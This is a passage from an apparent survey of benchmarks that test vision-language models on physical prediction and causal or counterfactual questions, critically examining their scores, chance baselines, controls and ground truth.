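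Disagreeing with people is also not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. A program that ran the physics simulator would always be right, so it would disagree with people about every video they got wrong. The 26.4% figure does undermine the claim that a model matching people's average must be solving the task as they do. The gaps between kinds of event are more useful for judging ability, because they point to cases such as dominoes, where the model is worse than its average suggests.

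### An invented result, checked step by step

Suppose a company reports that its VLM can predict spills as well as people. The test has 1,000 two-option questions, each with a short video of a cup on a kitchen table. Each video stops before the outcome. The model scored 80% and people scored 82%.

The items form 500 minimal pairs, and the model got both items right in 310 of them (62%). By the formula, it gave the same answer to both items in 36% of the pairs. Without the video, it could not have got both right in more than 25% of the pairs, so it clearly uses the video.

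**Controls.** An auditor notices that in 900 of the videos, the cups near the edge spill and the others don't. The model got 84% of these right. It got 44% right on the remaining 100, where, for example, a cup near the edge has a lid or a cup in the middle is about to be knocked over. The pairs could not have revealed this gap, because in most of them the cup's position differed between the two videos. With only 100 items, though, the 44% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

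**Simulated scenes.** The auditor generates 400 new scenes, half with the cup's position pointing to the right answer and half to the wrong one. The model scores 81% and 52%. The 81% is close to the original 84%, so neither leaked questions nor the artificial look of the scenes can explain much. If the model either works out the answer, goes by the cup's position or guesses, then:

works out + goes by position + half of guesses = 81%

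works out + half of guesses = 52%

The 29% difference is the share of scenes in which the model answers by position. The other 71% must account for the 52% of scenes the model gets right, so it works out the answer in about 33% of scenes and guesses in 38%. Real models won't divide so neatly, but this estimate is much more informative than the 80% figure.

The company's human score comes from three employees who watched each clip once, at double speed. The auditor recruits 60 volunteers and shows them the simulated scenes at normal speed. They get 91% right when the cup's position points to the right answer and 88% when it doesn't, a gap of 3 points. The model's gap is 29 points. The model disagrees with the volunteers' majority on 130 of the 400 scenes (a kappa of about 0.35), and the cup's position was misleading in 93 of those 130. The company can still say that its model uses the video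 and predicts some spills that someone judging only by the cup's position would get wrong, but it has no grounds for claiming that the model does this as well as people do.

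## What have questions about physical events shown?

Besides spills, testers ask whether a stack of blocks will stand, what holds an object up, how a collision will end, and whether an amount of something has changed. The dataset in *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) adds friction, flowing liquids, stretching and tearing, the use of tools, and races between two processes. Current models are fairly good at naming what happened in a video but much worse at working out an outcome they haven't seen, especially when it depends on a measurement.

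### Block towers

Psychologists have long studied people's intuitions about physics by showing them towers of blocks and asking whether the towers will fall. The task suits VQA because it needs only one picture and a yes/no question. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave five early VLMs photographs of 100 real wooden towers, each two to four blocks high. They first asked two easy questions to check that the models could see the towers. The models named the background colour almost perfectly, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did well at listing the blocks' colours from top to bottom. When asked whether the tower was stable, GPT-4V did slightly better than chance. Claude 3 Opus had a smaller advantage that could have been luck, and the other three models did no better than guessing.

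People averaged only 65.6% on the same photographs, which limits what the test can show. On 100 yes/no questions, a guesser scores 59 or more about 4% of the time, so a lucky guesser can score close to the human average. GPT-4V's judgements also differed from people's. Its answers accounted for about 7% of the variation in individual people's answers, while the average human judgement accounted for 35%.

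Training can make a model better than people at judging the balance of some block towers without teaching it to judge balance in general. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained two small versions of Qwen2-VL on 10,000 computer-generated images. After training on towers of two to four blocks, the models judged 68% to 83% of new towers of those heights correctly, compared with 62% to 71% for people. They did worse on taller towers, and they couldn't use what they had learned to say whether removing one block from a pyramid would make others fall.

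### Does the amount stay the same?

If somebody pours water from a tall glass into a wide one, the water level drops but the amount stays the same. Psychologists call this principle conservation. Jean Piaget, who first studied it, found that young children often think the amount has changed.

*Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models know that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. When shown three pictures, taken before, during and after such a change, GPT-4o was right 97% of the time. But the amount never changed in these items, so a model that always replied "the same" would have scored 100%. On single pictures of two rows of objects or two straws, GPT-4o was right only 31% of the time.

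Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, added the missing controls. Their test, Conservation-Bench, has 192 videos in which a number, length, size or volume stays the same. Each is matched with a video of the same kinds of objects in the same setting, in which the amount changes. Every question has three options, such as "the same", "more in the upper row" and "more in the lower row". The researchers varied the number of frames, how they picked them, and the wording of the prompt. This gave 60 combinations and 23,040 questions, which they put to 112 models.

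| Who answers | Amount stays the same | Amount changes | Average | Both videos of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who always says "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Somebody who guesses among the three options | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Most of the 112 models | 40–80% | 10–40% | just above 33% | under 10% |

People averaged 98.35%, though only six took part. The best model averaged about 69%, only modestly above the 50% it would get by always answering "the same". Models that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed (a correlation of −0.51). Much of the difference between models was therefore in how readily they answered "the same".

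Luo and colleagues then gave 62 models the same questions with blank white frames or with no frames at all. The models answered "the same" 71% to 86% of the time with blank frames, depending on the group of questions, and 68% to 74% of the time with text alone. With the real videos, they were right about unchanged amounts only about 60% of the time. The videos therefore made the models less likely to give their default answer, "the same", even when it was correct.

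Giving models as many as 16 frames instead of 3 made no reliable difference, and asking them to think step by step lowered their scores on number and length. Adding a definition of conservation to the question did not remove the bias in the 12 models tested. With a detailed written description of the video added, the same models still favoured "the same" for number and length but now favoured "changed" for volume and size. Larger models were somewhat better at noticing changes, but model size explained only about 24% of the variation in that score and 2% of the variation in scores on unchanged amounts.

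The paper's title is too strong, however. Luo and colleagues compare the pair scores with a chance level of 33.3%, but random guessing would get both answers in a pair right only 11% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all got more than a third of the pairs right, about three times the rate expected from guessing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

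### Predicting a chain reaction from a still image

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) tests whether models can predict something that a picture doesn't show, whereas conservation questions require them to follow what a video shows. Each item is a side-view drawing on a grid. Person A stands at the top beside a ball, and the question is "Who dies if A pushes the ball?" The ball sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as pits, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, which may hit the people nearby. Anyone touched by a moving solid object dies. A physics simulator determines who dies in each scene.

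The 854 items form 427 minimal pairs. The two pictures in a pair differ in a single measurement by one to three grid steps, where a step is usually a quarter of a square. This difference changes what happens to exactly one person, called the deciding person.

Ferrara asked the questions with four levels of help, each time in a fresh conversation that included all the earlier hints:

1. The model gets the picture, the rules and the question.
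2. It also gets a general reminder to consider quantities that could change the outcome.
3. It also gets a pointer to the deciding step in the chain.
4. It also gets the calculation that settles that step, with the numbers it needs.

In a text-only version, a written description with exact coordinates replaces the picture.

**The seesaw.** In one pair, a small wooden ball at the end of the chain drops into a bucket on the left arm of a seesaw. Person C lies on the ground under that arm, which has spikes on its underside. A stone counterweight on the right arm holds the spikes up. It is 1.25 squares wide in the first picture and 1.50 in the second. What matters is the turning effect, which is mass times horizontal distance from the pivot:

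- The ball has a mass of 0.6 × π × 0.5², or about 0.47, and lands 4.35 squares from the pivot, so its turning effect is about 2.04.
- With the narrower stone, the empty seesaw resists with a turning effect of about 1.85. The ball wins, the arm drops, and the spikes kill C.
- The wider stone adds roughly 0.5 if the block reaches the end of the arm, which raises the resistance to about 2.4. The ball is then too light, and C survives.

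Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction but wrongly predicted that C would survive in the first picture and die in the second. It got both right when it had the calculation.

Thirty models answered a subset of 124 items, and 16 of them answered all 854. The table gives results for seven of the 16. The last two columns show how often a model got every person's fate right in both pictures.

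| Model | Deciding person, no help | Deciding person, with calculation | Both pictures, no help | Both pictures, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 82% | 16% | 34% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53% | 78% | 5% | 22% |
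| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47% | 54% | 4% | 8% |

Guessing, or giving both pictures in a pair the same answer, scores 50% on the deciding person. After correcting for this, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly predicts the person's fate in about 50% of pairs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 22%. Both models appear to make some real predictions, but neither is reliable. The four Claude models that answered all 854 items gave the same answer to both pictures in 50% to 69% of pairs. They were also overconfident. In 63% to 76% of items, they put the deciding person's chance of dying at at least 80% or at most 20%, but they were right in only 59% to 63% of those cases.

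Three Claude models went through every level of help on the 124-item subset, with the picture and with text only. These are their scores on the deciding person:

| Model and input | No help | Reminder | Pointer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, picture | 59% | 60% | 65% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, text | 64% | 60% | 68% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, picture | 58% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
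| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text | 60% | 66% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, picture | 57% | 59% | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, text | 60% | 53% | 61% | 79% |

The pointer helped Sonnet noticeably but did little for the other two models, while the calculation helped all three a lot. Small differences in this table mean little, because Claude Opus 5.5's unaided score rose from 59% to 67% when Ferrara ran it a second time on the subset. Exact coordinates raised the unaided scores by 2 to 5 points, so misreading the picture explains few of the errors.

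The average does not show how greatly accuracy varied between mechanisms. The table gives accuracy on the deciding person for all 854 items, before and after Ferrara supplied the calculation.

| Mechanism | What decides the person's fate | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | where a ball lands after rolling off | 82% → 98% | 85% → 98% |
| Pit | whether the ball clears the gap | 70% → 93% | 78% → 93% |
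| Pendulum | how far a hanging ball swings | 51% → 68% | 65% → 55% |
| Notched ball | whether the notch faces down as the ball rolls over a head | 57% → 94% | 91% → 94% |
| Seesaw | which side has the larger turning effect | 61% → 99% | 66% → 98% |
| Dominoes | whether a falling domino reaches the next one or the person | 49% → 78% | 49% → 62% |
| Jump | whether the ball gets over a wall, and where it lands | 70% → 72% | 93% → 72% |

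Without a hint, GPT-6 Astra was right more than 90% of the time on notched balls and jumps, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't predict such events at all. Its score on jumps fell by 21 points when the hint gave it the calculation, even though that calculation, done correctly, gives the right answer for every item. The instructions for jumps and pendulums have several branches, and the Claude models often made mistakes on them too. GPT-6 Astra may also have abandoned a better method of its own to follow the hint.

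Ferrara didn't test people, so the results can't show that models are worse than people at this task. Few people could tell by eye whether a stone 1.25 squares wide would hold up a seesaw. Even on Physion's simpler scenes, people were wrong about a quarter of the time.

The calculation also includes quantities a still picture can't show, such as how fast a ball is moving when it reaches a ledge. A model could estimate some of these from the stated rules. In the seesaw scene, A's ball starts at 1.5 squares per second and rolls down 2.25 squares, so by conservation of energy it reaches about 5.6 squares per second. These estimates get harder after a few collisions, and nobody measured how well the models make them.

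Missing speeds can't explain the failures on dominoes, though. Under the test's rule, a domino knocks over the next one only if the gap between them is smaller than the domino's height, and both lengths are visible on the grid. The two models in the table still scored 49% without help.

### Choosing how a video ends

*DominoBench* scenes are simple drawings, and its pairs are close to a tipping point. Models also have difficulty predicting what happens in real videos, which are messier. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on real and AI-generated videos. In its prediction questions, a model sees the beginning of a clip and chooses the outcome from a list. Some wrong options describe a different event, while others differ only in degree, such as an object stopping just before a line instead of exactly on it.

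| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41% | 83% | 52% | 91% |
| Choose the mechanism behind an event | 57% | 78% | 69% | 77% |
| Predict the outcome | 48% | 47% | 48% | 59% |

The newer models were much better at ordering frames and better at recognising mechanisms, but GPT-6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.2 at prediction. The prediction scores appear to come from 135 questions, so each has a margin of error of about 8 points, and even Claude's ten-point gain is uncertain. The results include no human scores, and some of the endings may be hard for anyone to tell apart.

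Models were worse at predicting what happens next in AI-generated videos than in real ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that models rely on patterns common in real footage. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, since the correct answer is whatever happens in the rest of the clip. Generated videos often break the laws of physics, and unless the researchers removed every such clip, physically correct predictions would sometimes be marked wrong.

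*PhysVista* also asks models to rate how physically plausible a video is, from 1 to 5. GPT-6 Sol's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference ratings, the highest of the 16 models. Qwen3-VL-8B rated most videos 5, and its correlation was 0.02. Every real video has a reference rating of 5, so a model that rates most videos 5 can get nearly full marks on the real ones without judging their physics.

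### What happened, when and where

Naming an event correctly doesn't show that a model found it in the video, because a question about pouring or colliding already reveals much of the answer. In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) therefore asked ten open models for three things at once: a short description of the event, its start and end times, and a box around the place where it happened. They used 1,560 clips of cooking, handling objects, assembly-style tasks and traffic.

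They scored the times and boxes by overlap:

overlap = what the two share ÷ everything that either covers

If an event lasts from second 2 to second 6 and the model answers 4 to 8, the two intervals share two seconds and together cover six, so the overlap is 0.33.

| Model | Event described correctly | Overlap in time | Overlap of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
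| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 32% | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Qwen3-VL gave the best descriptions but was among the worst at identifying when the event happened. Qwen2.5-VL was much better at this, but a test that scored only the descriptions would have ranked it well below Qwen3-VL.

No model's average box overlap exceeded 0.073, but the models' errors may not fully explain the low scores. A detection program drew the reference boxes, and the researchers checked only about 120 of the 1,560 records by hand. They found that the right box was often unclear when hands covered objects or several vehicles were involved. Models also learn different ways of writing coordinates during training, so some boxes may be wrong only in format.

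Osmanli and colleagues also shuffled the frames of each clip while leaving the reference times unchanged. A model that had located the event should then score lower, because the event no longer happens at the reference time. But the combined score for all three parts rose for eight of the ten models. Most of the gains came on clips that the models had handled badly before the shuffle, which suggests that many of their times were guesses.

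The wording of the questions also affected scores. The researchers asked about the same events in three ways, and Qwen3-VL's combined score fell from 2.55 with physics-focused questions to 0.12 or less with the other two wordings. They expected shorter descriptions for those two, so part of the drop may come from a change in which style of answer scored well.

### Do models lack the physics, or fail to use it?

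These results could mean that models can't predict physical events, or that they know enough physics but don't apply it unless somebody sets up the problem. *DominoBench* gives the best evidence on which explanation is right, but it doesn't settle the question.

When Ferrara supplied the calculation, most of the leading models reached 80% to 92% on the deciding person. They can evidently do the arithmetic, compare the result with the scene, and follow the consequences. But the hint included the law and the numbers, so their success doesn't show that they would have known either. If they had all the necessary knowledge but weren't using it, a pointer to the seesaw should have helped nearly as much as the full calculation. For Claude Opus 5.5, the pointer added 6 points and the calculation another 26.

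The GPT-6 models are partly an exception, since they predicted jumps and notched balls well without any hint but scored near chance on dominoes.

Smaller open models seem to have trouble at several steps. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a model sees the result of one experiment, such as how far a block slid, and is asked about a new trial. It has to decide whether it can already answer and, if not, which measurement it needs next. The images come in pairs whose measurements differ enough to change the right decision. The best of six open models decided correctly for both images in only 5.9% of the pairs. The models also misread measurements, miscalculated, and gave answers in the wrong format.

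Probes of models' internal states suggest that models sometimes fail to use visual information they have encoded and sometimes fail to encode it at all. Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, asked models whether simulated videos were physically possible. On the dataset GRASP, where people score about 80%, no model exceeded 54%. They also trained probes on the open models. On GRASP, probes of the image encoder could distinguish possible from impossible videos, so the models had relevant information that their answers didn't reflect. On IntPhys 2, a harder set of videos, probes of both the image encoder and the language model did no better than chance, so the image encoder had apparently not captured the information the language model needed.

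Conservation-Bench found that models tend to answer that amounts stay the same, even when the frames are blank. They don't reliably detect when a video shows an exception, and restating the principle doesn't help them do so.

A separate program can also do the predicting. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a video as a simulation and runs it forward. The paper works through five examples from Physion++, a follow-up to Physion. Two VLMs answering without the simulation predicted contact in all five, while the simulation predicted it in only one. Five chosen examples are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they suggest that contact is another default answer, like "the same" in Conservation-Bench.

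A better test of the two explanations would split Ferrara's last hint into one that gives only the law and one that gives only the numbers. If the numbers alone were enough, the models would already know the physics and lack only the measurements. If they also needed the law, they would not know the physics, or at least not recognise which part of it applies.

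## What have questions about causes and counterfactuals shown?

Ferrara's question about who dies if somebody pushes a ball is causal because the answer is the effect of an action. Testers also ask why something in a picture happened, or what would have happened if one thing had been different. The best VLMs answer many such questions well, but general knowledge of what usually causes what is often enough to answer them correctly.

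### Three kinds of causal question

Many causal tests use the ladder of causation, a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three levels are association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if somebody changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different).

| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Has it probably rained here? | Yes, wet roads and rain usually go together. |
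| Intervention | If somebody hosed down the road, would rain become more likely? | No, hosing a road doesn't bring rain. |
| Counterfactual | It rained this morning. If it hadn't, would the road be dry? | No, the truck would have wetted it anyway. |

The three can have very different answers. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in this town, and the truck comes on 10% of days, whatever the weather. The road is then wet on 37% of days, and it has rained on 30 ÷ 37, or 81%, of those. Pearl writes "do" for something that somebody brings about on purpose:

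P(rain | road is wet) = 81%

P(rain | do(make the road wet)) = 30%

Pearl's method answers the counterfactual by inferring the background conditions from the photograph (the truck is there), changing one condition (no rain), and applying the rule "the road is wet if it rains or the truck comes". Under this rule, the road would still be wet.

A "why" question may not require causal reasoning. A model that always answers "Why is the road wet?" with "because it rained" is right about 81% of wet roads. It relies on a script, a familiar sequence of events, and only a photograph showing another cause, such as a truck wetting the road on a dry day, would expose this. Some published examples have the same weakness. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) illustrates the causal ladder with a photograph of a beach. Its answers are that a strong wind would topple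 the umbrellas or blow them away, and that the beach would be more crowded on a holiday weekend. Both would be right for almost any beach.

### Simulated worlds with known rules

*CLEVRER* (2019) introduced the best-known early test of causal questions about video. Its five-second videos show computer-rendered coloured shapes, like those in CLEVR, entering, colliding and leaving. It has four types of question: descriptive (what colour an object is), explanatory (what was responsible for an event), predictive (what will happen next) and counterfactual (what would happen without a certain object). Programs of the time did well on descriptive questions and poorly on the other three.

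A single overall score would have hidden weak results on causal and counterfactual questions. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) counts about 220,000 descriptive questions among the roughly 305,000 in total, so a program that got only those right would score 72%.

The counterfactual questions are hard to answer by just removing events from what happened in the video. Suppose a red cube knocks a green ball off course. Without the cube, that collision disappears, but the ball may now hit a blue cylinder that it missed in the video. As *PhysMind* explains, the simulator has to run the whole scene again, because removing one object can change every later collision. The scoring also makes guessing less effective, because a question can have no correct options, one or several, and a model has to judge each option separately. *Asking the World* (2026) uses a set with 4,280 of these questions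 and 14,228 options, an average of 3.3 per question. Flipping a coin for each option would get them all right on only about 10% of the questions.

The four question types can also help locate a failure. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) treats descriptive and explanatory questions as checks on perception, predictive ones as checks on physics, and counterfactual ones as tests of the ability of interest. By that logic, a model that got the counterfactuals right but the predictions wrong would probably be using a shortcut.

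*CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) tested models on three other small worlds: a pendulum and a light that cast a shadow, a ball dropped into a leaking glass of water, and a robot arm beside three coloured lights. Each world has four variables. In one task, the model is given a picture and asked, for each of the 12 ordered pairs of variables, whether the first directly causes the second to change. Most of the correct answers are "no". The first row below shows the score for always answering "no", calculated from the number of true causal links in each world.

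| Who answers | Pendulum | Water | Robot arm and lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 66.7% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27B | 66.7% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 91.6% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-VL2 scored exactly what a model that always answers "no" would score. The perfect scores on the pendulum are also weak evidence, since a model can know that lights cast shadows without looking at the picture. The lights beside the robot arm follow rules that their designers invented, so background knowledge helps less. But one picture of the lights cannot show which light controls which, so a wrong answer is hardly a failure of reasoning.

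In a second task, the model sees pictures from before and after a change, along with a list of which variables affect which, and has to name the variable that changed first. With no worked examples, the best scores were 44% on the pendulum, 48% on the water and 73% on the lights. Some models named the same variable nearly every time. It was often the pendulum's light, and Komanduri and colleagues suspect this is because the light is the most noticeable object. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 10.5% on the lights without examples and 66.1% with eight, so its low score was partly due to misinterpreting the task.

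The stronger models scored about 80% to 99% on the counterfactual task, but copying inflates these scores. The model receives the current values of all four variables and has to give the values that would hold if one of them were different. If the changed variable affects nothing else, copying the other three earns full marks. Komanduri and colleagues therefore also scored only the variables that the change should affect, and most models did notably worse. The task also resembles an intervention task. When the rules are deterministic and the model knows every value, it has no hidden background to infer from the picture, so asking what would have happened is the same as asking what will happen.

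### Causes and effects in photographs

Photographs are more varied than simulated worlds, but they make it easier to answer from scripts or by elimination. In *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 100 causal questions from VCR, a set of multiple-choice questions about scenes with people. They judged that a model could answer 46 of them just by recognising objects and activities. One question is why a person is holding on to a rope. Three of the options mention train tracks, tying the rope to something, or climbing over the boat, none of which the picture shows. A model can therefore choose the remaining option, "To keep from being washed away", without considering what the water would do to somebody who let go.

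Weng and colleagues then built two tests in which recognising objects doesn't help. They took "why" questions from the original VQA dataset and from VCR and turned each answer into two captions that differ only in the direction of cause and effect. One says that the rain caused the woman to hold an umbrella, and the other says that her holding an umbrella caused the rain. VQA-Causal has 1,947 images and VCR-Causal has 3,511, each with 12 such pairs in different wordings, such as "is caused by" and "leads to". People scored about 99% on VQA-Causal and 98% on VCR-Causal. Chance is 50%, and ten of the twelve models in the original comparison scored 52% or less. In the fuller table for VQA-Causal, 12 of 14 models did.

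The models could identify the rain and the umbrella, but not which was the cause. When nine of them had to pick the two true captions out of four about the objects and activities in the same pictures, they scored 72% to 96%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

However, these tests reveal little about vision. A reader can usually reject the wrong caption without seeing the image, for example because umbrellas don't cause rain. Without the images, the language model Vicuna scored 56% on VCR-Causal, higher than LLaVA-1.5 scored with them.

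Results for different wordings suggest that some models were reacting to word order. NegCLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, was right 60% to 70% of the time when the correct caption put the effect first ("the umbrella is caused by the rain") but only 26% to 39% when it put the cause first ("the rain leads to the umbrella"). One would expect this from a model that prefers captions beginning with the umbrella, whether or not they get the cause right. NegCLIP was therefore not guessing at random, although its average was 51%. Qwen3-VL, the newest model in the comparison, scored 42% and 44%, too far below chance to be bad luck with so many images. It may have reacted to the wording of the question, which asked whether each caption reflected "the proper causal relationship".

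Having models write out the causal steps exposes another gap. For the test in the beach example, Hoang and Hasan had eight open VLMs answer in ordinary sentences and, separately, write a short chain before answering, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Model judges marked both out of 10, and the researchers computed:

abstraction gap = (score for text − score for chain) ÷ score for text

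A model that scores 7 for its text and 2 for its chains has a gap of 0.71. Seven of the eight models had gaps above 0.50, with text scores of 6 to 8 and chain scores below 2.5. Hoang and Hasan take this as a sign that fluent causal language can hide a lack of causal understanding. But many chains were blank or malformed, so the low chain scores may only reflect trouble with an unfamiliar format. Training on 45,000 examples with chains didn't close the gap for most models, though one model had almost no gap before training.

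*CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) is a broader test of the newest models. GPT-5.1 wrote its 800 questions about 100 everyday photographs. Each question asks the model being tested to find the cause of something in the picture, predict what comes next, explain how a state came about, or predict the result of an intervention, such as removing a support. The model answers in its own words. It gets a third of a mark for identifying the right objects, two thirds if it also describes the right mechanism, and a full mark if its conclusion is right as well.

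Every question also comes in four harder versions. One replaces the objects' names with labels such as "Node_A". Another requires the coordinates of the relevant object. A third contains a false claim about the picture, which the model has to reject, and the last allows only a very short answer. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Plain question | Labels for names | Coordinates | False claim | Very short answer |
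|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 95.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 95.3 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 97.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3 | 48.3 | 32.3 | 94.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.4 | 43.5 | 46.2 | 71.6 | 47.9 |

Three models scored nearly the same on the plain questions but very differently on the harder versions. On average across the four versions, GPT-5.5 lost 10 points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 14 and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 30. These models came out by the spring of 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones.

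A drop in score does not show that a model was using a shortcut on the plain question. Giving coordinates and writing in very few words are separate skills, and a person with perfect causal understanding might do badly at both. On the version with coordinates, the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat both Gemini models. The version with labels is better evidence, since "Node_A" replaces the word that calls up a script, but the model also has to keep track of which label belongs to which object. Every model did better with the false claim than without it. Gao and colleagues suggest the claim may direct attention to the relevant part of the picture, though they add that the questions and marking also differ between the two versions.

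GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all scored higher on plain intervention questions, which ask what would happen after a change, than on finding the cause. Models may be able to answer many intervention questions from general knowledge, without using the picture, since an object that loses its support will usually fall. That would explain how they can predict the result of a change without first finding the cause. Results on the harder versions fit this explanation. Across the 14 models, scores fell most on intervention questions, by 22 points on average, compared with 13 for finding the cause.

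GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. Three people marked 280 of them, and in 77.5% of cases their majority agreed with GPT-5.1 on whether the answer was completely right. The gap of about one point between the top three models on plain questions therefore means very little.

### "What if" questions about real videos

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, was designed to combine real footage with protection against shortcuts. Sixteen annotators wrote questions about videos from cameras that people wore while cooking, climbing, repairing bicycles or playing sports. Each question has five options and comes in two versions, which differ in the wording of the wrong options and the order of all five. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. The researchers removed about 39% of the questions because a language model got both versions right without the video.

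| Type of question | Pairs | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (what happened) | 288 | 90.6% | 76.0% |
| Planning (what steps a goal needs) | 141 | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| Anticipation (what happens next) | 208 | 83.5% | 45.2% |
| Counterfactual | 89 | 76.6% | 49.5% |
| Hypothetical (what else could happen) | 67 | 75.9% | 52.2% |
| All | 793 | 84.8% | 61.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the six models, all from 2025 or earlier. It was furthest behind people on predicting what happens next, which fits the results on physical events. Counterfactuals were hard for people too. There were only 89 counterfactual pairs, so the model's score on them has a margin of error of about 10 points.

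The gap between people and models is smaller than it looks in the table, because models had to get both versions of a question right, while people seem to have been marked on each answer separately. The "hard" questions are those where at most 70% of people's individual answers were right. If people had needed to get both versions right, and their errors were independent, they would have scored at most 49% on these questions. Their published score is 60%, so it must count single answers. Models scored 10% to 12% lower when both versions had to be right, so Gemini would get roughly 70% by the standard applied to people, about 15 points behind them instead of 23.

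Some of the "counterfactual" items also need no counterfactual reasoning. In one, the question is whether a basketball player would have another ball available if the first got away, and a model only has to spot the one on the floor near the wall. Foss and colleagues add that strong models and people can answer a number of the questions from a single frame, because the end of a clip often reveals what comes next.

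CounterVQA, a larger set built from the same collection of videos, has 3,987 questions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*, describe three levels, with an example of each:

- Two neighbouring events are unrelated. If the cook had not poured the milk, would hot water still have gone into the mug? Yes.
- A chain links the events. If the cook had not opened the drawer, would the cucumber still have ended up in the bowl? No, because the bowl came out of the drawer.
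- The event never happened. If the cook had not opened the oven, would the egg still have been finished? Yes, since nobody opened the oven in the video.

GPT-4o scored 6.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, 60.1%. After extra training on causal chains, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 72.6%.

These scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing would get about half of such yes/no questions right, so ignorance alone cannot explain a score of 6.2%. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that simpler VLMs couldn't answer, which pushes similar models below chance, as B-Clean did on the microscope questions. The form of GPT-4o's replies may also have contributed. The answers are also unbalanced, because the instructions for writing the questions make the answer always "yes" at the first level and usually "yes" at the third. These two levels make up 73% of the test, so a model that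 said "yes" to everything could match the trained model's 72.6%. The trained model scored 70% to 76% at every level, so it did not do this, but the overall score alone could not have ruled it out.

One result suggests that reasoning is the weak point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.3% on the test, but it was right 98.2% of the time when Chen and colleagues asked whether the event in the question had happened in the video.

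### Who decides what would have happened?

Nobody can film what would have happened if a scene had been different, so each test needs another source of ground truth. With a simulator, the designers can delete an object and run the scene again. CoPhy, a test described in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), instead changes the starting positions and simulates the new outcome. The answer is exact if the question states precisely what changes. For example, removing a ball and keeping it still may lead to different outcomes, because a still ball can block something. Video games also work for questions about people, since a program can replay a game from a saved position.

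A video of a real event can't show what would have happened otherwise. If a footballer had not passed the ball, the player might have shot, dribbled or lost it. *CausalVQA* checks its answers to such questions against the most common human answer. Fifteen people answered each version, and Foss and colleagues dropped the 14% of items on which the most common answer differed from the answer key. This removes many faulty questions, but also any for which the key was correct and most people were mistaken. The remaining items therefore test whether a model expects what most people expect. That is a reasonable aim for a household assistant, but most people expected the wrong outcome on Physion's misleading videos.

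CounterVQA takes its ground truth from a language model, which read descriptions of the actions in each video and decided which actions caused which. People who checked a sample accepted 88% of the causal links. If the errors are independent, about 78% of two-link chains and 69% of three-link chains are entirely right. Some of the answers are also debatable. In one video of a bicycle repair, the question is whether the mechanic would still have adjusted the wheel without first adjusting the chain crank. The accepted answer is "no", on the grounds that the adjustment might have been less precise. An untrained model that answered "yes" was marked wrong, even though a less precise adjustment is still an adjustment. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) instead had experts draw the causal links by hand for its more than 3,000 questions.

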